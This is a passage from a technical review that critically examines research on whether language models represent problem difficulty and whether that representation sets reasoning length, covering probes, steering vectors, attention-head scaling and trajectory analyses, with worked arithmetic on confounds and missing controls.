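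In the appendix, Sheng and colleagues tried to change reasoning length through the logit alone, multiplying it by a factor γ. With γ = 2, the 7B model's reasoning on MATH500 dropped from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, its answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The other four models' reasoning length changed by less than 4%. With γ = 0.8, all five models reasoned for far longer, gave answers of one or two tokens and got almost everything wrong. They infer that the logit changes result from planning rather than cause it.

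Multiplying a logit is a poor test of that. Setting γ = 2 makes a token more likely if its logit is positive and less likely if it is negative. And if the end-of-thinking token's logit reaches 30 when the model would normally stop, γ = 0.8 reduces it to 24 and cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Subtracting a small constant from the logit at every step would be a fairer comparison. If this reproduced the lengths and accuracies that steering gives, there would be no reason to think r does anything else.

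### Saving tokens on easy questions

Sheng and colleagues subtracted r on questions that models tend to overthink. They used 100 questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and the Level 1 problems in MATH500. Reasoning became much shorter and accuracy held up. They suggest that models mistakenly reason too much on these questions.

This fits He and colleagues' finding that length hardly affects accuracy on questions a model nearly always solves. The result is weak evidence about difficulty, because any intervention that shortened the reasoning without damaging the model should produce it. The 100 questions are also too few to reliably detect a loss of a point or two.

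### Difficulty or length?

As the difficulty-sets-length account predicts, making a question look harder in the steering experiment produces more reasoning. The experiment has two advantages over the ThinkEdit experiment. The activations come from the end of the prompt, so they can't reflect checks and second attempts the model hasn't written yet. All the problems come from MATH, so r isn't simply a difference between two datasets.

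But the average reasoning length rises with each MATH level, so comparing hard problems with easy ones also compares problems that get long reasoning with problems that get short reasoning. If the model has a separate length signal at the end of the prompt, r will contain it, and that signal alone could produce the whole effect, as in the earlier example of a mixed direction. The proportionality between the norms and the extra tokens doesn't settle this, because either a difficulty signal that sets length or a length signal that happens to be larger for hard problems would produce it.

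One of the paper's own analyses suggests that r has a large length component. The team applied the length probe to r and got positive predictions in most layers, which they take as further support for r's role in planning. Yet the result follows almost automatically from how they built r. If the probe predicts 5,000 tokens on average for hard problems and 2,000 for easy ones, then

w·(m_hard − m_easy) = 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000

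Any probe that predicts more reasoning for harder problems will give a positive number here. (The paper's formula also adds the constant b, which should cancel when one activation is subtracted from another.) So the analysis shows that r overlaps with the direction that best predicts length, and this overlap makes r hard to interpret as a pure difficulty direction.

Another experiment hints that difficulty and thinking effort can vary separately. The team took 100 general questions from AlpacaEval and altered each with an attack designed to make reasoning models overthink while still answering correctly. The probe predicted much longer reasoning for the altered versions, even though the underlying questions were no harder. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model may have processed the altered prompts as harder.

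Sheng and colleagues claim that models set the length of their reasoning before reasoning begins, but they added r at every token, which could lengthen the reasoning even of a model that doesn't set the length in advance. Adding r only at the opening think tag would have tested the claim more directly.

### Controls and other models

The paper compares the end-of-thinking token with random tokens, but not r with random vectors. A random vector of moderate size probably wouldn't have the same effect as r. *VERS* (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B with directions that reduce expressions of doubt, and these cut the average output from about 2,160 tokens to between 1,240 and 1,340. A random vector of the same norm left it at 2,151. Sheng and colleagues steered different models at every layer, so this is only indirect evidence. In most of their tests, the effect also reversed with the sign of λ, which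 is hard to explain as general disturbance.

Their main experiments all used models built on Qwen. The appendix adds the 8B distilled model built on Llama, which learned its reasoning from the same R1 outputs. The length probe reached a correlation of about 0.85. The difference vectors were a little less alike, with cosines between 0.90 and 1.00 at layer 31. This model was much more sensitive to steering, and the team used strengths only a tenth as large:

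| R1-distilled Llama 8B | λ = −0.02 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 tokens | 3,042 | 3,457 | 3,654 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 75.2% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| AIME 2024 tokens | 10,366 | 11,050 | 11,623 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 26.7% | 39.0% | 41.7% |

The overall trend matches the Qwen results, though the lengths between these points go up and down a little. On AIME, the model lost 12 points of accuracy while its reasoning became only 6% shorter. Zhou and colleagues found that 500 tokens added only about 0.1 points on AIME problems in this range of lengths, though with a larger model and a different method. The negative push seems to have made the reasoning worse in some way other than by shortening it.

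The model wrote 3.4, 3.2 and 3.2 times as many tokens on AIME as on MATH500 at the three steering strengths. Steering therefore barely changed the ratio of tokens between harder and easier problems, as expected when every problem gets the same vector.

The evidence from other model families is stronger for prediction than for steering. Merzouk and colleagues predicted response length from the end of the prompt in Llama, Olmo, Mistral and Qwen3 models. They also steered Llama-3.1-8B with a vector from a probe trained on the number of tokens remaining. At layer 24, the average GSM8K response was 155 tokens at one end of the range of steering strengths and 283 at the other, compared with 227 without steering. Steering at layers 8 and 16 gave no steady trend. This experiment, too, had no random vector for comparison. Since the probe's labels recorded only length, a direction can produce the kind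 of effect that Sheng and colleagues found without being derived from difficulty labels.

Lugoloobi and Russell steered a mathematics model along the difficulty direction itself. Pushing the model towards "harder" lengthened its output, as Sheng and colleagues would expect, but lowered its accuracy.

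## Steering a mathematics model towards "easier" and "harder"

Lugoloobi and Russell derived their difficulty direction from ratings of how hard people find competition problems. When they steered a small mathematics model towards "easier", it wrote less, used more code and got more problems right.

### Reading difficulty in 60 models

The team first tested how widely models encode difficulty, using 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 500 questions each from AMC and GSM8K, and recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens that follow each question. They fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and token, using five-fold cross-validation with 400 training questions and 100 test questions per fold. A model's score is the rank correlation of its best probe. They also probed difficulty on Codeforces problems.

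| Questions | Who the difficulty scores come from | Best model | Weakest model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (steered later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Students | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| Codeforces | Human contestants | 0.811 | 0.524 | 0.541 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.580 | 0.369 | 0.454 |

The last column suggests that the gap between human and model-derived difficulty depends partly on the type of question. Scores on the two human-rated sets differ by 0.28, but those on Codeforces and GSM8K differ by only 0.09. GSM8K also covers a narrow range of difficulty, which lowers the correlation even for a good probe.

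Lugoloobi and colleagues still found a gap in their follow-up, which used the same AMC questions for both. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.64. Noise can't explain most of that gap, because the team ran the model 50 times per question, which keeps the standard error of each success rate to at most 7 percentage points.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the correlation with human difficulty stayed at 0.83 to 0.84. The team infers that extended reasoning makes it harder to extract how difficult a question is for a model. But the correlation for predictions from the question's words alone also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the model's remaining failures may have become harder to predict from anything in the question.

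The follow-up used its probes to choose between models, not to steer them. It sent each MATH problem to the model with the best predicted trade-off between success and cost, which matched the strongest model's accuracy for about 70% less money. An estimate of difficulty can therefore be useful to an outside system even if the model itself doesn't use it.

### The estimate is there before long reasoning

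The probe scores also allow a comparison that bears directly on reasoning length. Five of the distilled R1 models appear in the results alongside the models DeepSeek built them from:

| Parent model | AMC score, parent | AMC score, distilled R1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 | 0.851 |
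| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 | 0.846 |

The differences are all about 0.01 or less, which is roughly the standard error of a correlation this high with 500 questions. Distillation taught these models to write long chains of thought but hardly changed how well a probe could read human difficulty from the models.

If difficulty sets reasoning length in the distilled models, training must have linked length to a difficulty estimate that the parent models already had. On the shared-causes account, training could have produced a separate length signal without changing the difficulty estimate. Probe scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but they show that a model can encode difficulty without writing long chains of thought.

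### From probe weights to a steering vector

To steer, Lugoloobi and Russell used the probe's fitted weights w as the vector:

h′ = h + αw

They varied α from −3 to +3, with negative values pushing towards "easier". The push changes the probe's own prediction by a fixed amount:

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖²

The toy probe from the first section has w = (1/7, 1/7, 1/7), so ‖w‖² = 3/49. Steering with α = 3 raises its predicted difficulty by 0.18, on a scale where easy problems score 0 and hard ones score 1. If w is first scaled to length 1, the same α raises the prediction by 0.74. The paper doesn't specify the scaling, the layer or the token positions for steering, so a strength of 3 could raise the predicted difficulty modestly or take it far beyond that of any real problem.

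Steering along probe weights can also produce unrealistic activations. In the toy model, it raises the second number, although that number averages the same for hard and easy problems. The resulting activations can score as "harder" on the probe while differing from those of real hard problems.

### Accuracy by difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. They charted accuracy for problems grouped by predicted difficulty, and describe the direction of the changes without giving exact values. Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems, especially at a strength of −3. Steering towards "harder" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that +1 raised it on hard ones. Charts in the appendix show that responses get longer as steering moves towards "harder" and contain more Python code as it moves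 towards "easier".

The theory that perceived difficulty sets response length predicts the length result, but the accuracy result is harder to explain. Accuracy on hard problems rose, even though a model that represents a hard problem as easy should do too little work on it, so accuracy should fall most on those problems. Sheng and colleagues mostly saw the opposite in reasoning models, where steering towards "easier" often reduced accuracy.

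### Longer output without more thinking

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model that writes no thinking block, so the experiment measured the length of the whole response. Some of the longest responses contained no reasoning.

In the paper's main example, the model had to find how many positive numbers have a sum of 96, squares that sum to 144 and cubes that sum to 216. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the numbers must all be equal. Each is 144/96 = 1.5, so there are 96/1.5 = 64 of them. At α = −3, the model wrote Python, gave the right answer and stopped after 1,298 tokens. Both without steering and at α = +3, it repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached 3,000 tokens and never answered.

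Loops like this could produce both the length and accuracy effects. Suppose that 20% of unsteered responses loop until the limit, while the other 80% average 700 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The model then averages 1,160 tokens and scores 64%. If steering cuts the loops to 5% of responses and changes nothing else, the average falls to 815 tokens and the score rises to 76%. The model would seem to reason more briefly and more accurately, although its reasoning on the problems it finishes would be the same.

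Those percentages are invented, but loops can't have been the usual outcome. The unmodified model scored 64.7% on MATH500 in the same paper's training experiment, so if it did about as well here, at most about a third of its responses ended without an answer. Lugoloobi and Russell also report that steering to −3 shortened the output and increased the use of code on most questions. Fewer loops are therefore probably only part of the explanation. Comparing lengths on problems the model finished both with and without steering would show how much of the effect remains once loops are excluded.

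Code also complicates that comparison, because a few lines that call an equation solver can replace a page of algebra. A shorter response may therefore reflect a different method rather than less work.

### Why this model's accuracy moves so easily

Qwen2.5-Math's scores on MATH500 depend heavily on things other than difficulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested the 1.5B model with several prompt formats, also with a 3,000-token limit:

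| Prompt format | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% |
| Question alone | 61.8% |

Changing only the format moved accuracy by 40 points. Lugoloobi and Russell's starting score of 64.7% is close to the best score across those formats, so a badly chosen template probably wasn't lowering their model's accuracy. Still, a vector that makes this model respond in a more familiar style could raise its accuracy without changing any estimate of difficulty.

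Reinforcement learning shows the same sensitivity. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *random* rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that training amplifies the model's tendency to reason in code. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review treats the question as open. If the first explanation is right, steering towards "easier" may also have helped by amplifying the tendency to reason in code.

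More code doesn't help every model, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites evidence that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model improved mainly by switching from code to ordinary language. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or even harmed it. An accuracy gain in one Qwen mathematics model is therefore a poor guide to how the same intervention would affect other models.

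The closest parallel is *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025). They froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector for one layer at a time. The vector for the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. It worked mostly by making the model begin its response with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without any steering raised average accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vector for the second-to-last layer also made the model more likely to produce the symbols that start comments in Python.

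The difficulty vector could be tested in a similar way. In the "legitim" example, the steered response starts by introducing a step-by-step solution in Python. If giving the unsteered model that opening made its responses shorter and more accurate to the same degree, perceived difficulty would not be needed to explain the effect.

### Missing controls

The paper does not compare the difficulty vector with a random vector or another direction, in either the main text or the appendix. Positive and negative α have opposite effects, which is evidence against the idea that steering simply damages the model. But many other vectors could also help with one sign and hurt with the other, by pushing the model out of a loop or further into it.

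Indirect evidence suggests that an arbitrary vector would not work as well. Sinii and colleagues trained two replacement vectors in the 7B model that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy. An untrained random vector would presumably do worse. A more demanding control would be a vector for code, such as the average activation on responses that use Python minus the average on responses that don't. If it shortened output and raised accuracy as much as the difficulty vector does, the difficulty labels would account for little of the effect.

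The result may also not carry over to reasoning models. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* used much the same method to steer a property other than difficulty, susceptibility to misleading answers, with probe directions in two models. In a Llama model, the rate of such answers changed steadily from 31% to 69% across the range of steering strengths. In a distilled R1 model, it fluctuated by no more than 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend. Lugoloobi and Russell warn that their own steering effects may be specific to one model.

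### Difficulty during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the difficulty signal while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used a variant of GRPO, which has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The variant, from Liu and colleagues, removes a division by response length that had penalised long wrong answers too lightly. Training on 8,890 MATH problems from Levels 3 to 5 raised MATH500 accuracy from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

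The team saved the model at every step and fitted new probes each time. Probes for human difficulty on AMC stayed about as accurate or improved, particularly in the middle layers. Probes for model-derived difficulty on GSM8K deteriorated in the early and middle layers, by up to 50% in places. The abstract describes the human-difficulty probe as strengthening, but the caption to the layer-by-layer results calls it "mostly stable", which suggests the improvement was small.

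To separate this from the general progress of training, Lugoloobi and Russell subtracted a straight-line trend over training steps from both probe score and accuracy, then compared the remainders. Better AMC probes went with higher accuracy (slope +6.66, p < 0.001), and better GSM8K probes with lower accuracy (slope −0.63, p = 0.022). The slopes can't be used to judge which relationship is stronger, because the AMC slope could be steep even with a weak correlation if the AMC score barely moves while accuracy changes a lot.

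This evidence is correlational, and subtracting a straight line doesn't fully remove the effect of training time. Suppose accuracy and probe score both rise quickly and then level off, each following 1 − e^(−t/10), where t is the training step. After subtracting the best straight line, the same hump remains in both, so they correlate perfectly even if neither affects the other. Accuracy in this run peaked well before the end, so its path was not a straight line. The checkpoints also come from a single run, and neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes the p-values too small.

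To show that a better difficulty signal *causes* better performance, researchers would need to change the signal during training. For example, they could erase the difficulty direction in one run and compare its final accuracy with that of an ordinary run.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that steering towards "easier" and reinforcement learning may share a mechanism, since both increase the use of code. But training rewards correct answers, so it would favour any habit that helps this model reach them, regardless of how the model represents difficulty. Their saved checkpoints could help test this. If training works the same way as the steering vector, the trained model's activations on identical problems should lie further towards "easier" along the original direction than the untrained model's.

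## Scaling the attention heads that respond to difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell steered along a difficulty direction without identifying the parts of the network that write to it. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, searched for those parts among the attention heads. They picked heads whose output differs between hard and easy problems, whereas ThinkEdit picked its short-thinking heads from short chains of thought. Lee, Yin and colleagues then scaled the chosen heads' outputs up or down. Making problems look harder in this way made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write less, whereas it would be expected to write more if difficulty sets length.

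The paper also covers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B distilled R1 model. Only the distilled model is a reasoning model, so the token counts for the other two cover the whole response.

### A probe trained on DeepMath

The team recorded the final-layer activation h at the last token of each problem and fitted a linear probe with weights w to predict the problem's difficulty rating. The ratings, which run from 3 to 9, came from DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The probe's predictions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with these ratings in the three models.

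The ratings came from a language model, although Lee and colleagues describe them as human annotations. For *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate each problem six times and averaged the answers, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. The ratings do reflect difficulty to some extent, since Lee and colleagues found that several models' accuracy fell as the ratings rose.

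The bigger flaw is that the difficulty ratings partly correlate with the source of the problems. The 95,000 problems at levels 5 to 9 come mostly from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, while another 8,000 at levels 3 to 5 come from SimpleRL, an existing training set. Comparing level 9 with level 3 therefore also compares two sources, much like contrasting AIME with GSM8K.

The probe did much worse on MATH500, where the team applied it without refitting. Its rank correlation with the five difficulty levels was 0.47 in Qwen, 0.41 in Llama and 0.25 in the distilled model. The coarser scale explains some of the drop. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation compressed the difficulty information in the distilled model. It seems more likely that the DeepMath probe had learned features specific to DeepMath, because Lugoloobi and Russell found that distillation hardly changed how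 well they could read human difficulty with a fresh probe fitted to each model.

Lee and colleagues also controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token, which reduced the probe's correlation with difficulty to 0.43 in the distilled model, 0.29 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen. So in Qwen, whose heads they studied most closely, the probe adds little to those three simpler measures.

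### Scoring the heads

To score a head, the team set all the other heads in its layer to zero and calculated what the remaining one adds to the residual stream at the last token of the problem. If that vector is z, then

s = z·w / ‖w‖

is how far the head pushes towards "hard" along the probe's direction. The head's final score is the difference between its average push on level 9 problems and on level 3 problems:

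Δ = s_hard − s_easy

Because it compares two groups, this score ignores a head that pushes equally on every problem, which the ThinkEdit score would not. But it has a different weakness, which shows up with three made-up heads and a probe direction of (0.6, 0.8):

| Head | Output on hard problems | Output on easy problems | s_hard | s_easy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
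| E | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| F | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 |

Lee and colleagues treat a head with a negative Δ as one that responds to easy problems. Heads E and F have the same Δ, but E always pushes towards "easy" and F towards "hard", so doubling E's output would make a problem look easier and doubling F's would make it look harder.

In Qwen, the clearest differences were in the last layer. Heads 10 to 13 responded to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. This concentration may be partly due to the method, because the probe's direction comes from the final layer's output. A head in a middle layer could carry difficulty along another direction that later layers convert into the probe's direction. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026) later used the same score in *I²B-LPO* to examine a model trained with a new exploration method. They reported difficulty-sensitive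 heads in layers 24 to 27 but didn't intervene on them.

Llama showed no clear pattern apart from head 14 in its last layer. In the distilled R1 model, heads 10 to 13 had switched to responding to hard problems. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to distillation, but DeepSeek built this model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the heads may already have differed between those two models before distillation.

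### Changing how hard a problem looks

To make problems look harder to Qwen, the team multiplied the outputs of the four "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the four "hard" heads by 2. To make problems look easier, they swapped the multipliers. The probe's predictions moved as intended:

| DeepMath rating | Prediction, unmodified | Made to look easier | Made to look harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
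| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The paper calls this causal evidence that these heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. However, some movement was almost guaranteed. The probe reads the output of the final layer, and the heads add their vectors directly to that output. Multiplying a head by α therefore changes the prediction by

(α − 1) × (w·z)

plus whatever the layer's feed-forward block does in response. Suppose the "hard" heads together contribute +0.5 to a prediction and the "easy" heads contribute −0.6. Doubling the first group and cutting the second to a tenth changes the prediction by 1 × 0.5 + (−0.9) × (−0.6) = 1.04, about the size of the shift at level 3. This calculation would hold even if the rest of the model made no use of difficulty.

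### Shorter answers to harder-looking problems

Lee and colleagues then counted the tokens in Qwen's answers to the easier problems:

| DeepMath rating | Tokens, unmodified | Tokens, made to look harder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 809 | 692 | −14.5% |
| 3.5 | 971 | 848 | −12.7% |
| 4.0 | 1,108 | 938 | −15.3% |
| 4.5 | 1,009 | 980 | −2.9% |
| 5.0 | 1,060 | 1,015 | −4.2% |

They conclude that models like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tend to stop early on challenging problems instead of making more attempts. They connect this to a pattern in unmodified models. As DeepMath problems got harder, output length first grew, then dropped sharply in some models and kept growing in others. The drop resembles the one in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which began near the point where accuracy collapsed.

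There is good evidence that some models do this. *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise strings from a formal language described in the prompt, found that models stopped increasing their token use quite early as the task got harder. Where the reasoning was visible, they had switched from sound strategies to shallow guesses. The paper calls this "quiet quitting".

Newer models show the pattern too. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark made up largely of unsolved problems. From the easiest of its four levels to the hardest, the average length of failed attempts fell from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.6's failed attempts didn't get shorter, averaging 60,900 tokens at the easiest level and 64,100 at the hardest.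 Three open-weight models switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens on harder problems, which the paper interprets as abandoning each line of reasoning sooner. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail" and submitted a guess.

A rise and then fall in answer length as difficulty increases doesn't explain the Qwen result well, although it could produce shorter answers to problems that look harder. After the intervention, a level 3 problem had a predicted difficulty of 3.8, close to the 3.5 for unmodified level 4 problems. Qwen wrote 1,108 tokens on those level 4 problems, compared with 809 on level 3 problems, so making a level 3 problem look like a level 4 problem should have lengthened the answer. The reduction was also largest at levels 3 to 4, whereas giving up should be most common on the hardest problems.

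### Length in all three models

Lee and colleagues also ran two controls, scaling either randomly chosen heads or heads whose activations had a similar norm to those of the selected heads. The table gives the difference in average output tokens between scaling the selected heads and each alternative. A dash marks a comparison that the paper doesn't list.

| Model | Problems made to look | Against no intervention | Against random heads | Against norm-matched heads |
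|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Easier | −108 | −90 | −89 |
| Qwen | Harder | – | – | +36 |
| Distilled R1 | Easier | – | – | −49 |
| Distilled R1 | Harder | – | – | −101 |
| Llama | Easier | – | – | – |
| Llama | Harder | +267 | +365 | +289 |

Llama wrote 267 more tokens when the intervention was meant to make problems look harder, and Qwen wrote 108 fewer when it was meant to make them look easier. Both results fit the idea that difficulty sets answer length. But Qwen also wrote less in the earlier experiment, which was meant to make problems look harder. The two Qwen experiments suggest that scaling these heads in either direction can shorten its answers.

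The most useful missing figure is the change in Qwen's answer length, relative to no intervention, when problems are made to look harder. It would show whether the result behind the "giving up" explanation held up in the better-controlled test. The only comparison listed for that condition has Qwen writing 36 tokens more than when norm-matched heads are scaled. Qwen could still have written less than with no intervention if scaling the norm-matched heads shortened its answers even further.

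Both comparisons listed for the distilled model are with norm-matched heads, so they don't show whether either intervention made the output longer or shorter than normal. The differences may also be relatively small. In experiments by Azizi and colleagues, this model averaged about 4,000 tokens on MATH500, and a 101-token difference would be about 2.5% of that.

All nine listed differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01). But there are 18 possible comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain why it lists these nine. If the others showed no effect, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests.

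### The held-out checks

The first experiment used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the effect of scaling them. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues split the data into separate parts for training the probe, choosing the heads and testing the intervention. They measured its effect with a second probe, Probe B, which they had trained on different problems. The table shows how much each intervention changed Probe B's prediction, with the random-head results averaged over five draws:

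| Model | Problems made to look | Selected heads | Norm-matched heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Easier | −0.135 | −0.158 | −0.370 |
| Qwen | Harder | −0.045 | +0.064 | −0.139 |
| Distilled R1 | Easier | −0.653 | +0.537 | −0.073 |
| Distilled R1 | Harder | +0.379 | +0.833 | +0.039 |
| Llama | Easier | −0.273 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Llama | Harder | +0.003 | −0.030 | −0.082 |

Only some rows support the paper's claim that the controls had "substantially weaker effects" or moved predictions in the opposite direction. When the aim was to make problems look easier to Qwen, random heads lowered the predicted difficulty almost three times as much as the selected heads, and norm-matched heads lowered it slightly more than the selected heads. When the aim was to make problems look harder, the selected heads lowered Qwen's prediction instead of raising it. In the distilled model,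 norm-matched heads raised the predicted difficulty more than twice as much as the selected heads.

Scaling worked most clearly when the aim was to make problems look easier to the distilled model and to Llama. In both, the selected heads had a much larger effect in the intended direction than either control. The output of a third probe, this one a classifier of easy and hard problems, also moved in the intended direction, by −0.105 in the distilled model and −0.100 in Llama. In Qwen it moved slightly the wrong way, by +0.023.

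The original head-scoring method could produce failures like Qwen's. It selects heads by how much their push differs between hard and easy problems, but the effect of scaling them depends on which way they push. A group containing several heads like F would move the prediction in the wrong direction. Averaging the random draws can make the random-head control look weaker than it is. If two random sets of heads moved the prediction by +0.4 and −0.4, their average would be zero even though each had a large effect. Lee and colleagues don't report the spread across draws.

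Together with the token counts, these results pose a more serious problem for the idea that difficulty sets length. Scaling the selected heads cut Qwen's output by 108 tokens compared with no intervention and by 90 compared with random heads, so random heads must have cut it by only about 18. Yet the random heads lowered predicted difficulty much more than the selected heads did. In Llama, scaling the selected heads added 267 tokens but raised predicted difficulty by only 0.003. In both models, the change in length didn't follow the size of the change in difficulty, at least as Probe B measured it.

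### What a last-layer head can affect

Even a perfect match between predicted difficulty and length would be hard to interpret, because these heads are in the last layer. Attention in each layer takes as its input the residual stream entering that layer, so attention at later tokens can't use the last layer's output. The model uses that output only to predict the next token, so scaling a last-layer head can affect later reasoning only by changing which tokens the model writes.

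If a model estimates difficulty at the end of the prompt and uses the estimate to set the length of its response, it would have to do so in earlier layers, which the intervention doesn't change. The selected heads might carry a copy of the estimate, and scaling the copy wouldn't change the original. So the inconsistent results don't refute the claim that estimated difficulty determines response length, and consistent results wouldn't have confirmed it.

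Scaling the heads could still change length by changing how the model opens its answer or how likely it is to produce the token that ends the response. The probe's direction does seem to be related to the text the model is writing. When Lee and colleagues applied the probe partway through Qwen's answers, predicted difficulty stayed roughly steady until the answer was complete, then fell. Within an answer, it was higher at numbers. Scaling heads that write along this direction might make numbers, or the end of the answer, more or less likely without changing the model's representation of how hard the problem is.

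A better test would fit a difficulty probe in a middle layer, choose attention heads from that layer or earlier, and scale them only at the last token of the prompt. Later layers and later tokens could then use the altered difficulty estimate.

The paper also reports accuracy only for unmodified models, not under any of the interventions. If Qwen was stopping its reasoning too early when problems looked harder, it should have got more of them wrong. If it was leaving out unnecessary explanation, its accuracy could have stayed the same, as in the compression experiments by Azizi and colleagues. Reading the shortened answers would also help distinguish these possibilities, since reasoning that stops too early may end in a guess or an unfinished calculation.

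## Steering along difficulty with length factored out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo removed from their data whatever varied with reasoning length, then fitted a difficulty direction. Steering the 7B distilled R1 model along this direction didn't change its reasoning length. They concluded that difficulty can be read from the model's activations but has no causal role in the pattern they were studying, which concerned the path the activations take during reasoning. Only one of their four tests measured how much the model wrote.

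### How directly the activations travel

As a model writes, its activation at a given layer moves from token to token and traces a path through activation space. The team recorded this path every 10 tokens and calculated its directness:

directness = distance from first point to last point / total distance travelled

A path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) is 7 units long and ends 5 units from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a straight path.

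Longer paths tend to score lower on directness even if nothing else differs. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so directness is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Since hard problems get longer chains of thought, their paths would look less direct for this reason alone. To correct for this, the team regressed directness on the logarithm of reasoning length and kept the remainder, which is how much more or less direct a path is than its length predicts. They then correlated this remainder with each problem's Rasch difficulty, estimated from the answers of 32 models.

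On Codeforces problems, correcting for length changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness across six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, so harder problems had more direct paths than expected for their length. The corrected correlation was close to zero in comparable models without reasoning training (−0.04) and small for reasoning models on MATH (+0.05). The results depend considerably on how length is removed. Two other methods gave results whose rank correlations with the main ones were −0.003 and −0.62.

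### Finding the difficulty direction

The team then tested whether a linear difficulty signal produces this pattern. They took activations at ten evenly spaced points in each chain of thought, averaged them over repeated attempts, and regressed length out of both the activations and the difficulty scores. They then trained a ridge probe, which penalises large squared weights, to predict the remaining difficulty from the remaining activations. The difficulty direction d̂ is the probe's weight vector at the layer and point where it predicted best, scaled to unit norm.

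The 7B model's probe explained about 21.5% of the variation in length-adjusted difficulty on Codeforces, while five simple features of the prompt, such as its word count, explained about 4%. The probe therefore captured more than surface wording, but it was much less accurate than Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for human difficulty.

### Three tests on recorded activations

In the projection test, the team subtracted the component along d̂ from the recorded activations and recalculated directness. Its correlation with difficulty changed by no more than 0.02% at any of five layers in the 7B reasoning model, about as much as when they removed random directions.

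In the erasure test, the team fitted a probe for difficulty, removed its direction, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until the probe explained less than 2% of the variation in difficulty. That took three rounds on Codeforces and six on MATH. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness barely changed, going from 0.4829 to 0.4828 on Codeforces and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 on MATH.

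These results rule out the idea that paths are more direct on hard problems because the activations move far along a readable difficulty direction. This is unsurprising, because each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. If movement were spread evenly over them, one direction would account for 0.03% of the squared distance and six for 0.17%. A small component can still have a large effect on what later layers compute, but removing it from recorded activations doesn't test for that.

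The third test was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. Here the third variable was the difficulty that a probe could read at the end of the prompt. The team compared how much of the variation in the path's shape this reading explained with how much the true difficulty explained. The ratio was 0.17 on Codeforces (95% interval 0.001 to 3.159) and 5.05 on MATH (95% interval 0.75 to 371), but these intervals are so wide that the results are compatible with almost any conclusion.

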